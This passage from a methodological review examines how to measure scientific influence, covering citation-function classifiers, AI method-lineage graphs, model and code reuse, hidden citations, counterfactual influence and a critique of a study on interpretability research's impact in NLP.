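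Labellers should not see citation counts or the program's answers. In the experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, seeing the counts changed respondents' opinions of a paper's quality, though it had no measurable effect on their ratings of its influence. If the program also uses citation data, as Valenzuela and colleagues' classifier does, its answers and the labellers' might agree because both reflect the paper's fame. Hiding the counts cannot remove this risk entirely, because authors will still recognise famous papers.

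Finally, researchers should report recall and false-positive rates separately for each group they want to compare, such as fields, publication years or papers of different lengths. None of the studies described here meets all these conditions. To measure a false-positive rate of about 10% to within one percentage point, researchers would need roughly 3,500 citations labelled as uninfluential in each group, more than Zhu and colleagues had in their whole dataset. The authors who replied to Pride and Knoth labelled about 13 citations each, so each group would need around 300 authors. At the same response rate, researchers would have to send more than 9,000 invitations per group.

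## Tracing which methods were built from which

Even a well-validated prediction that one paper influenced another doesn't identify what the later paper took from the earlier one. If a paper introduces a network design, a training trick and a dataset, a team that only downloads the dataset and a team that rebuilds the network will both cite it. A method may also appear in several papers under different names. Some researchers have therefore begun to link methods instead of papers, and to label each link with how the later method relates to the earlier one.

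### From a million papers to a graph of methods

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-Atlas*, built such a graph from 1,030,314 AI papers published between 1965 and 2025. They began with a hand-picked list of 247 well-known methods, then had a language model scan the papers for more. They kept a new name only if it appeared in the method sections of at least three papers and a team member approved it. The resulting list has 8,155 methods and a lookup table that matches alternative names to them, such as "vanilla Transformer" to the Transformer.

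Next, a language model read each paper's introduction and method sections, along with the title and abstract of every reference. It gave each reference one of seven labels.

| Label | What the citing work does with the cited method | Counts as descent? |
|---|---|---|
| Extends | Adds a capability or component to it | Yes |
| Improves | Makes part of it better, for example faster, without changing its core | Yes |
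| Replaces | Swaps an essential part for a different kind of mechanism | Yes |
| Adapts | Moves it to a new field, task or type of data | Yes |
| Uses component | Includes it as a supporting part | No |
| Compares | Only tests against it | No |
| Background | Mentions it for context or motivation | No |

For every link except those labelled background, the model then copied passages from the citing paper describing the older method's limitation, the new mechanism and its drawbacks. A simple program searched the paper for these passages and deleted the link if any were missing. It also deleted links in which the cited paper was dated later than the citing paper. The finished graph has 9,410,201 links.

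The quotation check guards against invented evidence, but it only matches text. A model could accurately quote a sentence saying that existing methods are slow and still wrongly label the new method as an extension of the cited one.

### Testing the graph against surveys

Wu, Zhang and colleagues validated the graph against 30 survey papers. A language model extracted methods and relations from each survey, and researchers corrected the results against the survey. This gave 2,268 methods and 1,462 relations. The graph contained 91.0% of the methods. For 89.7% of the relations, it had a path between the two methods. Evaluators compared these paths with the surveys and judged 92.0% of them correct, which implies that the graph correctly recovered about 83% of all the relations.

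Finding a path is a weak test, because the path may run through any number of other works. The graph has about nine links per paper. If every paper had nine links to earlier work and none overlapped, four steps back would lead to 6,561 papers and five steps to 59,049. Real links overlap a great deal, but paths probably connect many unrelated methods. The benchmark can't show how many, since it contains only pairs that a survey describes as related. A graph that linked every method to all earlier ones would get a perfect score for finding paths. Counting how often a path connects two methods picked at random from the right years would be a useful control.

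In a harder test, a search algorithm started from one method and had to return a whole chain of its ancestors and descendants. It recovered 79.0% of the steps in the surveys' chains, compared with 23.2% for the best simpler search and 0.7% for random walks through the same graph. This is better evidence that the links are informative, because chance almost never produces the right chain.

For ConvNeXt V2, an image-recognition network, the algorithm found all five stages of the survey's chain in the right order, starting with a 2014 network called VGG. But it also wrongly listed Caffe, a software toolkit, as an ancestor of VGG. The search follows only the four descent labels, so the model must have mislabeled a link about software as descent.

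Such errors are common. In a separate check, the model that labelled the graph chose the right label 70.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model. Confusing "extends" with "improves" does little harm, since both count as descent. But the model was also instructed to avoid "background" in borderline cases, and later steps were left to remove the mistakes. If its errors were independent, it would label all three links in a chain correctly only 35% of the time.

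Agreement with surveys is also limited evidence of influence. Survey authors learn a field's history largely from the papers themselves, including the introductions that the model read. If the designers of a famous method gave a tidy but inaccurate account of its origins, the survey and the graph would probably both repeat it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues call every link except background "causal", even "compares", but the labels come from how authors describe their work. A team that found a design by trial and error and later presented it as a fix for a known weakness would get the same "extends" link as a team that set out to fix that weakness. Even a correct "extends" label doesn't show whether the team would have built something similar without the earlier work.

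### Building on a method and competing with it

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a much narrower relation in *LINEAGE*. Despite the name, a link in their graph means only that a later paper ran an earlier method as a baseline. They instructed a language model to leave out datasets, tools, internal modules and papers cited as inspiration. They ran the model on papers from 17 leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, and the final graph has 164,948 links between 67,502 papers.

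This relation is easier to check, because baselines usually appear in a paper's tables and figures. Two PhD students independently read each of 150 papers. After resolving disagreements, the team counted 970 baseline relations. On 50 of the papers, the students and one of the study's authors agreed closely, scoring 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. The program found 94% of the 970 relations, and 92% of those it reported were correct. These scores may be slightly high, because the team compared twelve versions of the program on the same 150 papers and kept the best.

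The figures describe the extraction, not the finished graph. Wu, Fan and colleagues built the graph to test search engines, but very popular baselines connected so many papers that almost everything looked related. To fix this, the team deleted 73,127 of the 238,075 links, or 31%. If 92% of the links were correct before this step, roughly three-quarters of the deleted links were genuine comparisons, even if every incorrect link was deleted. Counting baseline use in the final graph would therefore miss many comparisons, probably including many with the most popular methods.

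The two graphs would treat the earlier invented finding about refusal probes very differently.

| What the later team did | Label in Intern-Atlas | Link in LINEAGE? | Uptake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a second probe and tested the result against the original | Extends | Yes | Likely |
| Built a detector that reads only the model's written output, and ran the probe as a baseline | Compares | Yes | Not in the detector |
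| Put the unchanged probe inside a larger monitoring system | Uses component | No | Depends on the alternatives |
| Moved its monitor to the middle layers after reading the finding | Probably background | No | Yes |

A link in LINEAGE doesn't show whether one method descends from another or competes with it. One of its sample graphs, on planning paths for many robots or other agents at once, includes an algorithm called LaCAM and a later paper called *Improving LaCAM*. An improved version builds on the original and normally competes with it too. Intern-Atlas allows only one label per link, so it would record only one of these relations. If the graphs were combined, a pair with both a descent link and a baseline link would probably be a method and its improved version, while a pair with only a baseline link would more likely be two rivals.

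Wu, Fan and colleagues warn that readers may mistake their graph for a complete map of scientific influence, but they somewhat encourage this by describing their sample graphs as showing "method evolution". The graphs show which methods researchers thought they had to beat or reviewers expected to see.

### Counting who used a model

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, traced the use of foundation models across all of science, collecting 1,629 models and 522,248 papers that cite them. They used GPT-4.1-mini to sort 1.43 million in-text citations into the same three categories that Fogelson and colleagues used: background, using the model unchanged, and extending it by further training. They counted a paper as adopting a model if at least one of its citations fell into either of the last two categories.

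Over the most recent five years, only about 38% of the citing papers had used or extended a model, so counting citations overestimated adoption by 160%. Adoption grew from 0.06% of all publications in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024, when it reached 38% in linguistics and 19% in computer science. On average, the models were between three and six years old when researchers published work using them.

To validate the program, the team hand-labelled 100 citations in each category and estimated that the program wrongly marked 2.8% of background citations as uses and 1.8% as extensions. These small errors add up because a single wrong label is enough to count a paper as an adopter. If errors are independent, a paper with ten background citations has a 38% chance of at least one. The team therefore hand-labelled about 300 more citations from papers with different numbers of citations and used them to correct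 the totals. Without this correction, the estimates would have been 22% too high for adoption and 124% too high for extension.

The correction covers false alarms but not missed adoptions, which occur when researchers cite a model once in the introduction and later use it without citing it again. The team argues that missed adoptions matter less, because a paper that adopts a model offers several chances to detect it. The labels also came from outside readers, but outsiders are probably better at judging whether researchers ran a model, which is a fairly factual question, than at judging influence.

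The list of models leaves out the original Transformer because its creators published a design but no trained model for others to use. Many of the language models on the list use that design. The study can therefore count the papers that use a particular Transformer model, but it can't measure the influence of the design itself.

### Reused weights, code and datasets

Reuse of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, is the strongest evidence of descent that doesn't depend on how authors describe their work. A developer who fine-tunes a model starts from a copy of its weights, so the new model could not exist in the same form without the old one. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped such relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

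The map relies on tags that name each model's parent, so it misses models without a tag and those that companies fine-tune in private. Documentation is incomplete, and a third of the models have no descriptive page. The map also includes descendants that involved little research. IBM's Granite 3.1 has 18 direct descendants, of which 13 are quantizations, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Making a quantization requires access to the model but is only weak evidence that the model changed anyone's research.

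Copied code also proves access to the earlier work, but researchers often have to infer the copying from acknowledgements. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) examined the code released with papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They assume that authors who acknowledge another code repository have typically borrowed or modified its code. The most acknowledged 20% of repositories received 81.5% of the acknowledgements. But an acknowledgement can be a courtesy, and borrowed code may only load data. Private code leaves no public trace, and the share of papers with public code fell at all five conferences in 2025.

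A team that rewrites a method from its published description copies no code, but its repository may still name the paper. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) describes a study of 20,000 repositories that cite papers, in which over half implemented other people's methods and 40% referred to their owners' own work. Counting every repository that cites a paper would therefore mix reuse with self-promotion and record-keeping. Releasing code also doesn't show that anyone else has used it. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), nearly 80% of respondents said they published code at least sometimes, but only 9.5% said that people outside their group reused it most of the time or always, though they may not hear about all the reuse.

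Dataset reuse is harder to trace. Macalaba and Solatorio (2026), in *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature*, point out that no system comparable to Google Scholar tracks it and that authors refer to datasets inconsistently. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for brain-inspired computing, instead counts citations to the papers that introduced the datasets. These counts can include perfunctory citations, since authors can cite such a paper without using the data.

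How much reuse researchers find also depends on where they look and what they count. *How are research data referenced?* (2025) found 369 references to the datasets in one repository through Google Scholar and 292 through a database called DataCite Event Data, with little overlap. About 7.4% of the datasets had more than one reference, but only 1.3% had a reference from a publication that shared no authors with the dataset. Even confirmed reuse doesn't show that the team reusing a dataset needed that particular one.

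### Why findings leave fewer traces

Findings are harder to trace than tools. Later work usually can't run without the tools it uses, but a finding can change a decision and leave little or no trace. For the team that moved its refusal monitor to the middle layers, the only evidence is a layer number in its code. A finding that some approach fails is even harder to trace, because its main effect may be that researchers don't run certain experiments.

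The method graphs have the same limitation. Intern-Atlas counts citations for motivation as background, so a paper that supplied a later team's research question gets no descent link. Its designers wanted an "inspired by" relation, but found that authors describe inspiration in the surrounding narrative and rarely attach it to a citation, so they added these links by hand. A comparison based on such graphs, or on reused code and weights, would make a field that produces tools look more influential than one that produces findings, even if both had changed the same number of decisions.

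*Sci-Reasoning* (2026) tries to trace ideas directly. It used GPT-5 to choose five to ten key predecessors for each of 3,819 AI papers, including works that shaped the problem as well as the method. But GPT-5 relied partly on phrases such as "inspired by" and on how often the paper mentioned each work, so it can miss influences that authors mention briefly or not at all.

In *Idea Traces*, Snyder and Heer (2026) had a language model compare the full texts of two papers and list the problems, methods and findings they share, and what the later paper changed. This can reveal connections that citations miss. They mention a paper on a literature-review tool that discusses "boundary objects", a concept from sociology, without citing the work that introduced it. They suggest that the concept has become ordinary vocabulary in the field, as plate tectonics did in geology.

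Ten researchers rated 110 of the similarities and differences the system found, and 81% of the accuracy ratings were at least 5 out of 7. These ratings suggest that the descriptions fit the papers, but they don't show that one paper influenced another. Two papers can share a problem because one took it from the other, or because many researchers were working on it that year.

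## Whether the later method would have differed without the finding

To choose between these explanations, an investigator has to ask what the later researchers would have done without the finding. The difference between that and what they did is the finding's *counterfactual influence*. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so the investigator has to infer it from other evidence.

### What to remove from the imagined history

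A finding, or anything else, had counterfactual influence on a team's method at a given date if the method would have been different at that date without it. The answer can depend on exactly what one imagines removing.

| What is missing | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The team's knowledge of the finding, from any source | Whether learning of it changed this team's choice |
| One paper that reports the finding | Whether the change depended on that paper |
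| The discovery itself, until a given date | Whether the change depended on anyone having made the discovery by then |

The difference condition for uptake is that the later method would have been different if the team hadn't known about the finding. A funder deciding whether a project was worth its cost would usually care more about whether the method would have been different if the paper had never existed, since other researchers might have made the same discovery anyway.

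### The usual argument

People who say that a finding influenced a method often rely on an argument like this:

1. The later paper cites the finding.
2. Its method matches the finding.
3. Its authors knew of the finding in time.
4. No other source would have led them to the same method.
5. Therefore, the finding changed the method.

The citation is the easiest part to check, but the cited finding may not have influenced the method's design. Tahamtan and Bornmann point out that journals and reviewers sometimes require authors to cite certain documents, so authors can add a reference after the research is over.

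A match between a method and an earlier finding is stronger evidence of influence when it is less likely to occur by coincidence. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance that the finding about refusal probes determined where a team placed its monitor at 20%. If half of uninfluenced teams use the middle layers anyway, a match raises that chance only to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 33%. If the team had instead matched the finding on an unusual setting that only 2% of uninfluenced teams would pick, the chance would rise to 93%.

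Publication dates are a poor guide to what researchers knew when they designed a method. Cronin describes a two-tier system in which scientists hear preliminary results through informal networks and use journals mainly as an archive. A method can therefore depend on a finding that was published after it, and its designers may not have read an older paper until the design was complete.

The claim that no other source would have led the team to the method is the hardest to support, because it concerns events that never happened. The team might have got the idea from a different paper or from its own comparison of layers. The finding and the monitor could also have had a common cause, such as new software that made it easy to record middle-layer activity.

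The premise "no other source" is also too narrow, because a team can arrive at a method without any source. In the earlier example, one team chose a middle layer because its software already stored that layer's activity. The premise therefore has to exclude every other way of arriving at the method, including convenience and chance. But this broader premise establishes the conclusion almost by itself. If a team chose the middle layers and would not have done so without the finding, the finding made a difference whether or not anyone cited it. Poor timing or a poor match can still refute a claim of influence.

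### Duplicates, head starts and cancelled projects

Suppose two laboratories independently discover in the same month that refusal probes work poorly on the last layer. A team reads one of the papers and moves its monitor to a different layer. If that paper had not existed, the team would have read the other one and made the same change. The design would have differed only if both papers were missing. Neither paper alone therefore made a counterfactual difference to the monitor, even though the team learned the finding from one of them and used it.

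The Shapley value, which Ebrahimi and colleagues considered for dividing credit among references, would give each laboratory half the credit, because whichever paper is counted first contributes the whole finding and the other adds nothing. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't measure what would have been lost if one laboratory had closed.

In other cases the finding only makes the change happen sooner. If the team moved its monitor in 2024 but would otherwise have done so in 2026 after its own tests, the finding's influence is better described as a two-year head start than as a yes or no. Those two years can matter a great deal if the monitor is catching failures in the meantime, and the difference can become permanent if other teams standardise on the early version.

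A negative result can have a large effect without being cited. Suppose a group plans to spend a year building a last-layer monitor, reads that the last layer works poorly, and cancels the project. The finding has redirected a year of work, but the group never writes the paper that would have cited it. Their next project may be on a different subject, so they have no reason to mention the finding there either. Any method that starts from published papers will undercount this kind of influence.

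### A causal estimate for deep learning and interpretability

A comparison group can sometimes be used to estimate what would have happened without a finding. Suppose that among teams that attended a talk about the probe finding, the share monitoring the middle layers rose from 20% before the talk to 60% afterwards. Among similar teams that did not attend, it rose from 20% to 45%. If we looked only at the teams that attended, we would attribute the full rise of 40 percentage points to the talk. The *difference-in-differences* method subtracts the other teams' rise of 25 points, which gives an estimated effect of 15 points. It assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the talk.

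Ochiai and Matsuo (2025), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, applied this method to entire research topics. They used 318,061 papers from 39 AI-related venues in Microsoft Academic Graph, a publication database that labels papers by topic automatically. For deep learning, the treated group was every paper with a topic label containing "neural network", and the control group was all the others. They compared 2007–2011 with 2013–2017 because a neural network's success in a 2012 image-recognition contest had helped popularise deep learning.

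For interpretability, they used the label "interpretability" and compared 2010–2015 with 2016–2020. They split the periods at 2016 because LIME, a well-known method for explaining a model's individual predictions, appeared that year.

| Research field | Deep learning | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 42.15% | 17.44% |
| Natural language processing | 35.31% | 4.09% |
| Speech recognition | 6.02% | 5.14% |
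| Machine learning | 5.76% | 1.46% |
| Classical AI | 5.05% | 1.54% |
| Data mining | 3.84% | 1.91% |
| Average | 16.35% | 5.26% |

Ochiai and Matsuo conclude from the averages that deep learning had 3.1 times the impact of interpretability. It isn't clear what this ratio compares, because they present the same deep-learning figures once as changes in the number of publications and once as changes in citations between fields. They also give two formulas for these figures, one for a relative change and one for an absolute change.

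The deep-learning estimates also failed the test for parallel trends in most fields. Neural-network papers were already on a different path from other papers before 2012, so the later gap can't all be due to that year's breakthrough. Ochiai and Matsuo acknowledge this and add that other trends at the time could have affected the results.

Even a flawless version of this study would measure a topic's growth, not its effect on other people's methods. If more researchers write interpretability papers, and those papers cite more work in other fields, the estimate can rise without any outside team changing its design. Practical influence may even lower the estimate. A vision team that redesigned its network after reading an interpretability paper would probably publish under other labels, which would put its paper in the control group, and any resulting growth in that group would reduce the estimate.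 Ochiai and Matsuo concede that their basic method is unsuitable if the topic affects control papers in this way.

To estimate the finding's effect on methods, researchers would have to record which method each team used as the outcome and know which teams had encountered the finding, as in the invented example of the talk. The data also end in 2020, before most interpretability research on today's large language models.

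### Influence without a citation

Citation data also miss influence when authors stop naming their sources. The extreme case is Merton's obliteration by incorporation, which explains why geologists no longer cite the founding papers of plate tectonics. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, estimated how common this kind of omission is. They analysed the text around citations in physics papers to find catchphrases, such as "quantum discord", that almost always refer to one topic. They matched each topic to its founding papers, the ones authors usually cite for it. If a paper used the catchphrase but cited none of the founding papers, they counted a *hidden citation*.

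Meng and colleagues found 343 such topics. On average, founding papers had 0.98 hidden citations for each ordinary one, though the researchers call their figures for individual papers provisional. The ratio varied widely. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation had 8.8 hidden citations for each ordinary one, while a typical topic with 5,000 citations had only about 1,000 hidden ones. After twenty years, authors who mentioned a topic were about 20% less likely to cite its founding papers. The pattern also appeared in computer science, including for deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error.

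A hidden citation can be as perfunctory as an ordinary one, because an author can use a catchphrase without using the idea. About 60% of the papers with hidden citations cited another work, often a review, a book or an extension of the original idea, that cited a founding paper. That work may well have been their source for the idea. Hidden citations can also be detected only when a finding has its own name, such as "quantum discord". The observation that refusal probes work better on middle layers would probably never get one.

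Uncited use is easier to establish for shared resources such as biobanks, which store biological samples and health data for research. A team that thanks a biobank for data has very likely used the data. *Quantifying the Impact of Biobanks and Cohort Studies* (2024) examined 500 biobanks and counted articles that named a biobank in the title, abstract or acknowledgments without citing the paper that introduced it. Such articles made up 77.1% of those by users of the GTEx Project, which studies gene activity in human tissues, and 10.6% of those by users of the Generation R Study.

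The biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts tried to count the influences that authors do not cite. For *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), they read 15 randomly chosen papers on the history of genetics, a subject they knew well, and reconstructed the bibliography each one needed. According to Nicolaisen, they estimated that the papers needed at least 719 references to cover the influences visible in them. The papers contained 216, or 30%. Coverage in individual papers ranged from 0 to 64%. Ten years later, the MacRobertses said that 30% was typical of botany, zoology, psychology and the other fields they knew.

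These estimates rest on the judgment of two readers who did not ask the authors what they had used. A reader can see that a paper contains an idea from earlier work, but not whether the authors got it from that work, a textbook or a teacher. Pandey and colleagues found a far lower share missing, but they asked authors only about the works that most directly inspired the research, whereas the MacRobertses counted every influence they could detect.

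Defenders of citation analysis, including Small according to Nicolaisen, reply that large numbers of references indicate influence even if individual reference lists are unreliable. This works if authors omit sources more or less at random, because a larger sample reduces random errors, but it won't correct a habit that most authors share. *Problems of citation analysis* (MacRoberts and MacRoberts, 2010) found a different pattern in articles on biogeography, the study of where species live. Authors cited certain types of influential article but not others, and they made extensive use of work that was rarely or never cited.

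### Influence visible in changing language

Some researchers have tried to detect influence without using citations at all. Gerrish and Blei (2010), in *A Language-based Approach to Measuring Scholarly Impact*, assumed that an influential article changes the words that later articles use. Their model gives each article an influence score and describes the vocabulary of a topic roughly as follows:

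next period's word weights = this period's weights + the sum over articles of (influence score × word counts) + random drift

The model also scales down the articles' effect on words that are already common. The program uses only the texts and their dates to infer the scores that best explain how the vocabulary changed. If articles about "parsing" were rare until one article used the word heavily, and many more followed, that article would tend to score highly.

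Gerrish and Blei compared the scores with citation counts in three collections. They also tried a much simpler measure, based on whether an article's words became more frequent after it appeared. The table shows the best correlations for each approach.

| Collection | Articles | Full model | Simple measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational linguistics, 1964–2002 | 7,561 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| *Nature*, 1869–2008 | 34,418 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
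| *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 1914–2004 | 12,145 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In reruns of the model with shuffled dates, the correlation never exceeded 0.018. This makes it unlikely that the results are due to something unrelated to time, such as longer articles getting both higher scores and more citations. But the test can't distinguish an article that started a trend from one that joined it early. If a conference talk makes a term popular, the first papers to use the term may score highly even if nobody reads them.

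The weak correlations are also hard to interpret. The model may measure influence badly, or it may detect influence that citation counts don't reflect. We can't use citation counts to tell which, because the model is supposed to improve on them.

Gerow, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring discursive influence across scholarship*, added information about authors, institutions and journals to a model of this kind. They found that winning a Nobel Prize or working at a highly ranked institution increased an author's influence on later language. Compared with their measure, citations favoured authors who stayed in one field and undervalued work that affected many topics or was "ahead of its time". Some of that work may have shaped later research slowly, but some may only have resembled it, as Matthew's account of natural selection resembled Darwin's.

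Later studies have kept using citations as the test. *Follow the Leader* (2019) found that documents that are early to use words in new senses get more citations, and *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence* (2022) used papers' early effects on language to improve citation forecasts. Both results suggest that language can help predict which papers will matter, but an early sign of a trend can help forecast it without causing it. Many changes of method also don't change the vocabulary. For example, a team that moves its monitor from one layer to another can describe both versions in the same words.

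### Tracing a single decision

The MacRobertses' advice for finding out what influenced a piece of research was to "head for the lab bench, stick close to the scientist as he works". *Process tracing*, which historians and political scientists use to explain particular events, applies a similar idea after the fact. The investigator lists the possible explanations for a decision, works out what evidence each would have left behind, and looks for that evidence in dated records.

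Published papers are weak evidence of whether a later method would have differed without the finding. Cronin describes interviews in which Gilbert and Mulkay found that scientists' accounts of their work changed as it approached publication. In the formal versions, the scientists left out their theoretical commitments and the effects of their personal relationships. Records made during the project are therefore more useful.

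| Evidence | Rival explanation it can help exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | The authors added the citation later to justify a finished design or satisfy a reviewer | Whether they acted on the finding or merely knew it |
| Code history | The team had already made the choice before it learned of the finding | Why the code changed |
| Rejected alternatives | The team had no other workable option, or would have made this choice by default | Whether the team would have changed its mind later |
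| Interviews | The idea came from a talk, a colleague or another paper | Influences that people have forgotten or misunderstood |

Suppose the team that moved its refusal monitor shares all its records. On 3 March, its code reads the last layer. On 10 March, someone posts the probe paper in the team's chat, and on 12 March a colleague rewrites the code to read the middle layers, with the note "last layer looks bad, see paper". The paper was posted before the code changed, which rules out a justification added afterwards. The rewrite took two days of extra work, so the team probably didn't make the change for convenience. It probably hadn't found the answer itself either, because the experiment log contains no earlier comparison of layers.

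The team's plan for April could still change the conclusion. If it included a test of every layer, the team would probably have found the problem within weeks without the paper, so the paper saved them about a month. If the plan went straight from the last-layer monitor to release, the paper may have changed the final product. Plans and rejected designs are especially valuable because they come closest to showing what the team would otherwise have done.

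The records can mislead too. Researchers often release their code in a single upload that omits earlier versions, and teams proud of a decision may be more willing to share its history. Interviews can help an investigator find the right files, but people are often wrong about what influenced them, so an interview alone seldom rules out a rival explanation. Process tracing is also slow, so it is better suited to a few important methods, such as training models on people's preferences between outputs, than to thousands of citations.

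This counterfactual test has a rare advantage for negative results, because the investigator can start from plans instead of papers. Grant proposals, project schedules and abandoned code branches contain plans for experiments that researchers never ran. An investigator could list these experiments and ask why researchers dropped each one. Some projects will have run out of money or lost a key person, but a dated message in which a researcher wrote that someone else had already shown that the approach fails would be good evidence of influence that no citation index could contain.

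## The influence of interpretability research

Critics of interpretability research complain that it describes AI models but doesn't help anyone build better ones. For example, a team may find and publish which layer of a model holds some piece of information, but the result may not suggest anything for developers to change. The largest test of this complaint uses citations and a survey, both of which are weaker evidence of influence than plans or code histories would be.

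*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) studied natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It defined "interpretability and analysis" broadly, as work that aims to deepen understanding of how NLP models, methods or systems behave or work inside. A study of why translation models fail on rare words would count, as would one that traces a computation through a model's layers. Results for the whole category may therefore not hold for research on models' internals.

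### A graph of 185,384 papers

Mosbach and colleagues began with 9,248 papers published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences. They used Semantic Scholar to add the papers that cite these or are cited by them, which gave a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. Both conferences have had a submission track for interpretability and analysis since 2020, and 477 of the original papers belonged to it. The team trained a classifier on titles and abstracts to sort papers from elsewhere into tracks.

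Interpretability papers attract slightly more citations than most. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper from that year, where 50% would mean no difference. Only the ethics and large language model tracks did better that year. Interpretability papers also had the second-highest median betweenness of any track, so they often connect other papers in the graph.

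Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the area, but this result depends on the classifier. On 556 papers that Mosbach and colleagues also labelled by hand, the classifier never mislabelled another paper as interpretability, but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers. The team considers its estimates conservative because of these misses, but here they exaggerate outside interest, because a missed paper's citations to interpretability work are counted as coming from outside. The result still held when the team counted only conference papers, whose tracks are known. Of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers in that count, 1,437 (63%) came from other tracks. The share of references that went to interpretability papers ranged from 11.2% in papers on large language models to 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis.

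Like other citation counts, these are weak evidence of access and no evidence that a finding changed what outside researchers did.

The function labels seem less favourable to interpretability. Semantic Scholar's program marks citations as background, method or result. Influential interpretability papers get mostly background citations, followed by method citations, and few comparisons of results, whereas the most cited papers from all tracks get mostly method citations. The two groups would get different labels even if they were equally influential, because the labels follow the SciCite scheme, which counts a finding that supplied a research question as background and a downloaded dataset as method. Interpretability papers mainly offer findings, while the most cited papers mainly offer datasets, models and methods. The difference in labels therefore doesn't show that people mention interpretability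 without using it.

### A survey of 138 people

Between March and June 2024, Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Respondents could tick more than one way that interpretability research influenced their own work.

| Reported effect | Work on interpretability | Work on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Provides new research ideas | 91% | 60% |
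| Changes their view of what models can and can't do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Only nine people said interpretability had no influence on their work. The typical respondent from outside the area said they "sometimes" used its concepts in day-to-day work, while the typical respondent inside it said "often".

The 60%, about 50 people, is the study's best evidence that interpretability changes what outsiders do, because a new research idea can change a project's question. Their answers imply access and suggest that the research made a difference. They don't establish correspondence, because the question was about a whole area of research and not a specific finding, so nobody can compare "new research ideas" with the projects that followed. Respondents could also name up to five papers that had influenced them, and 29 papers came up more than once. Asking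 respondents what each paper they named had changed would have come much closer to measuring uptake.

The respondents were also self-selected. The team advertised the survey through its own networks, social media and mailing lists, under a title that mentioned interpretability's impact on progress. About 39% of respondents worked on interpretability, while only 5% of the conference papers in the graph were about it. Respondents from other areas who spent 12 minutes answering were probably more interested in interpretability than their colleagues. PhD students made up 41% of the sample, which included only five full professors and one practitioner who was not a researcher. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the people who decide how companies build their models.

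Self-interest doesn't explain all the answers, however. Most respondents agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without interpretability findings, but not that the progress would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability, read a lot of it or often used its concepts gave it less credit than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that specialists may know the area better, or that they judge it by its average paper while outsiders see mainly the famous ones. This was the survey's most direct question about whether the findings made a difference, since it asked respondents to imagine the field without them. But it is much harder to imagine how a whole field would have developed over five years than how one's own last project would have gone.

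Respondents also valued interpretability more for some topics than for others. Of those surveyed, 72% called it "very important" for work on bias, and 63% said the same for work on reasoning and factual accuracy. For the engineering of large language models, 31% said it was not important, the highest share for any of the five topics. The complaint is mostly about such engineering, so the survey gives it some support.

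### Papers with the "highly influential" flag

Two members of the team read the titles and abstracts of 556 papers from the graph, and of the 29 papers that respondents had named more than once, and labelled their themes. The largest group was 456 papers from outside interpretability that Semantic Scholar had flagged as highly influenced by at least one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over a third of these 456 proposed new methods. Mosbach and colleagues call those papers concrete counterexamples to the claim that interpretability doesn't influence improvements to models.

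Some citations of interpretability research may reflect real influence. Several papers that propose new methods for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, cite an analysis of what makes such examples work. If the researchers chose or arranged the examples differently because of that analysis, all three conditions for uptake hold. Papers on reducing bias cite collections of stereotyped sentences. Researchers can use such a collection to measure a model's bias before and after applying a method they designed without it. In that case they needed the collection, as they would need a baseline, but it didn't shape the method.

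Titles and abstracts rarely contain enough detail to separate these cases. The one-third share also needs a comparison, because NLP researchers often propose new methods. Among the 50 most cited papers from outside interpretability, which the team chose without regard to the flag, 32% proposed a new method. These papers are not typical, but the similar share suggests that the one-third figure may reflect how often NLP papers propose methods, regardless of what influenced them.

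Some of the 456 papers counted as outside work may be interpretability papers. The classifier labelled 488 of the 556 hand-labelled papers correctly and never wrongly called a paper interpretability, so all 68 errors must be interpretability papers that it missed. Yet only 50 of the 556 were supposed to be interpretability papers. The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent if the classifier recognised those 50 and the readers judged another 68 to be interpretability papers too. If all 68 were among the 456, about 15% of the supposedly outside papers were interpretability papers.

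### Whether leading work is driven by interpretability

The best-known result concerns the 50 most cited papers from outside interpretability research, which are mostly widely used datasets, models and methods. These papers often cite interpretability work, and Semantic Scholar flagged 22 of them as highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that leading work acknowledges interpretability findings but is "likely not driven by them", though the paper's closing summary omits "likely".

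The flag can't support either version, because it is an automatic prediction with error rates high enough to explain almost any result here. In the test by Valenzuela and colleagues, the program wrongly flagged about 8% of unimportant citations. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a paper that cited seven interpretability papers without being influenced by any of them would have a 44% chance of at least one flag. The observed share is also 44% (22 out of 50), so possibly none of the 50 papers was highly influenced.

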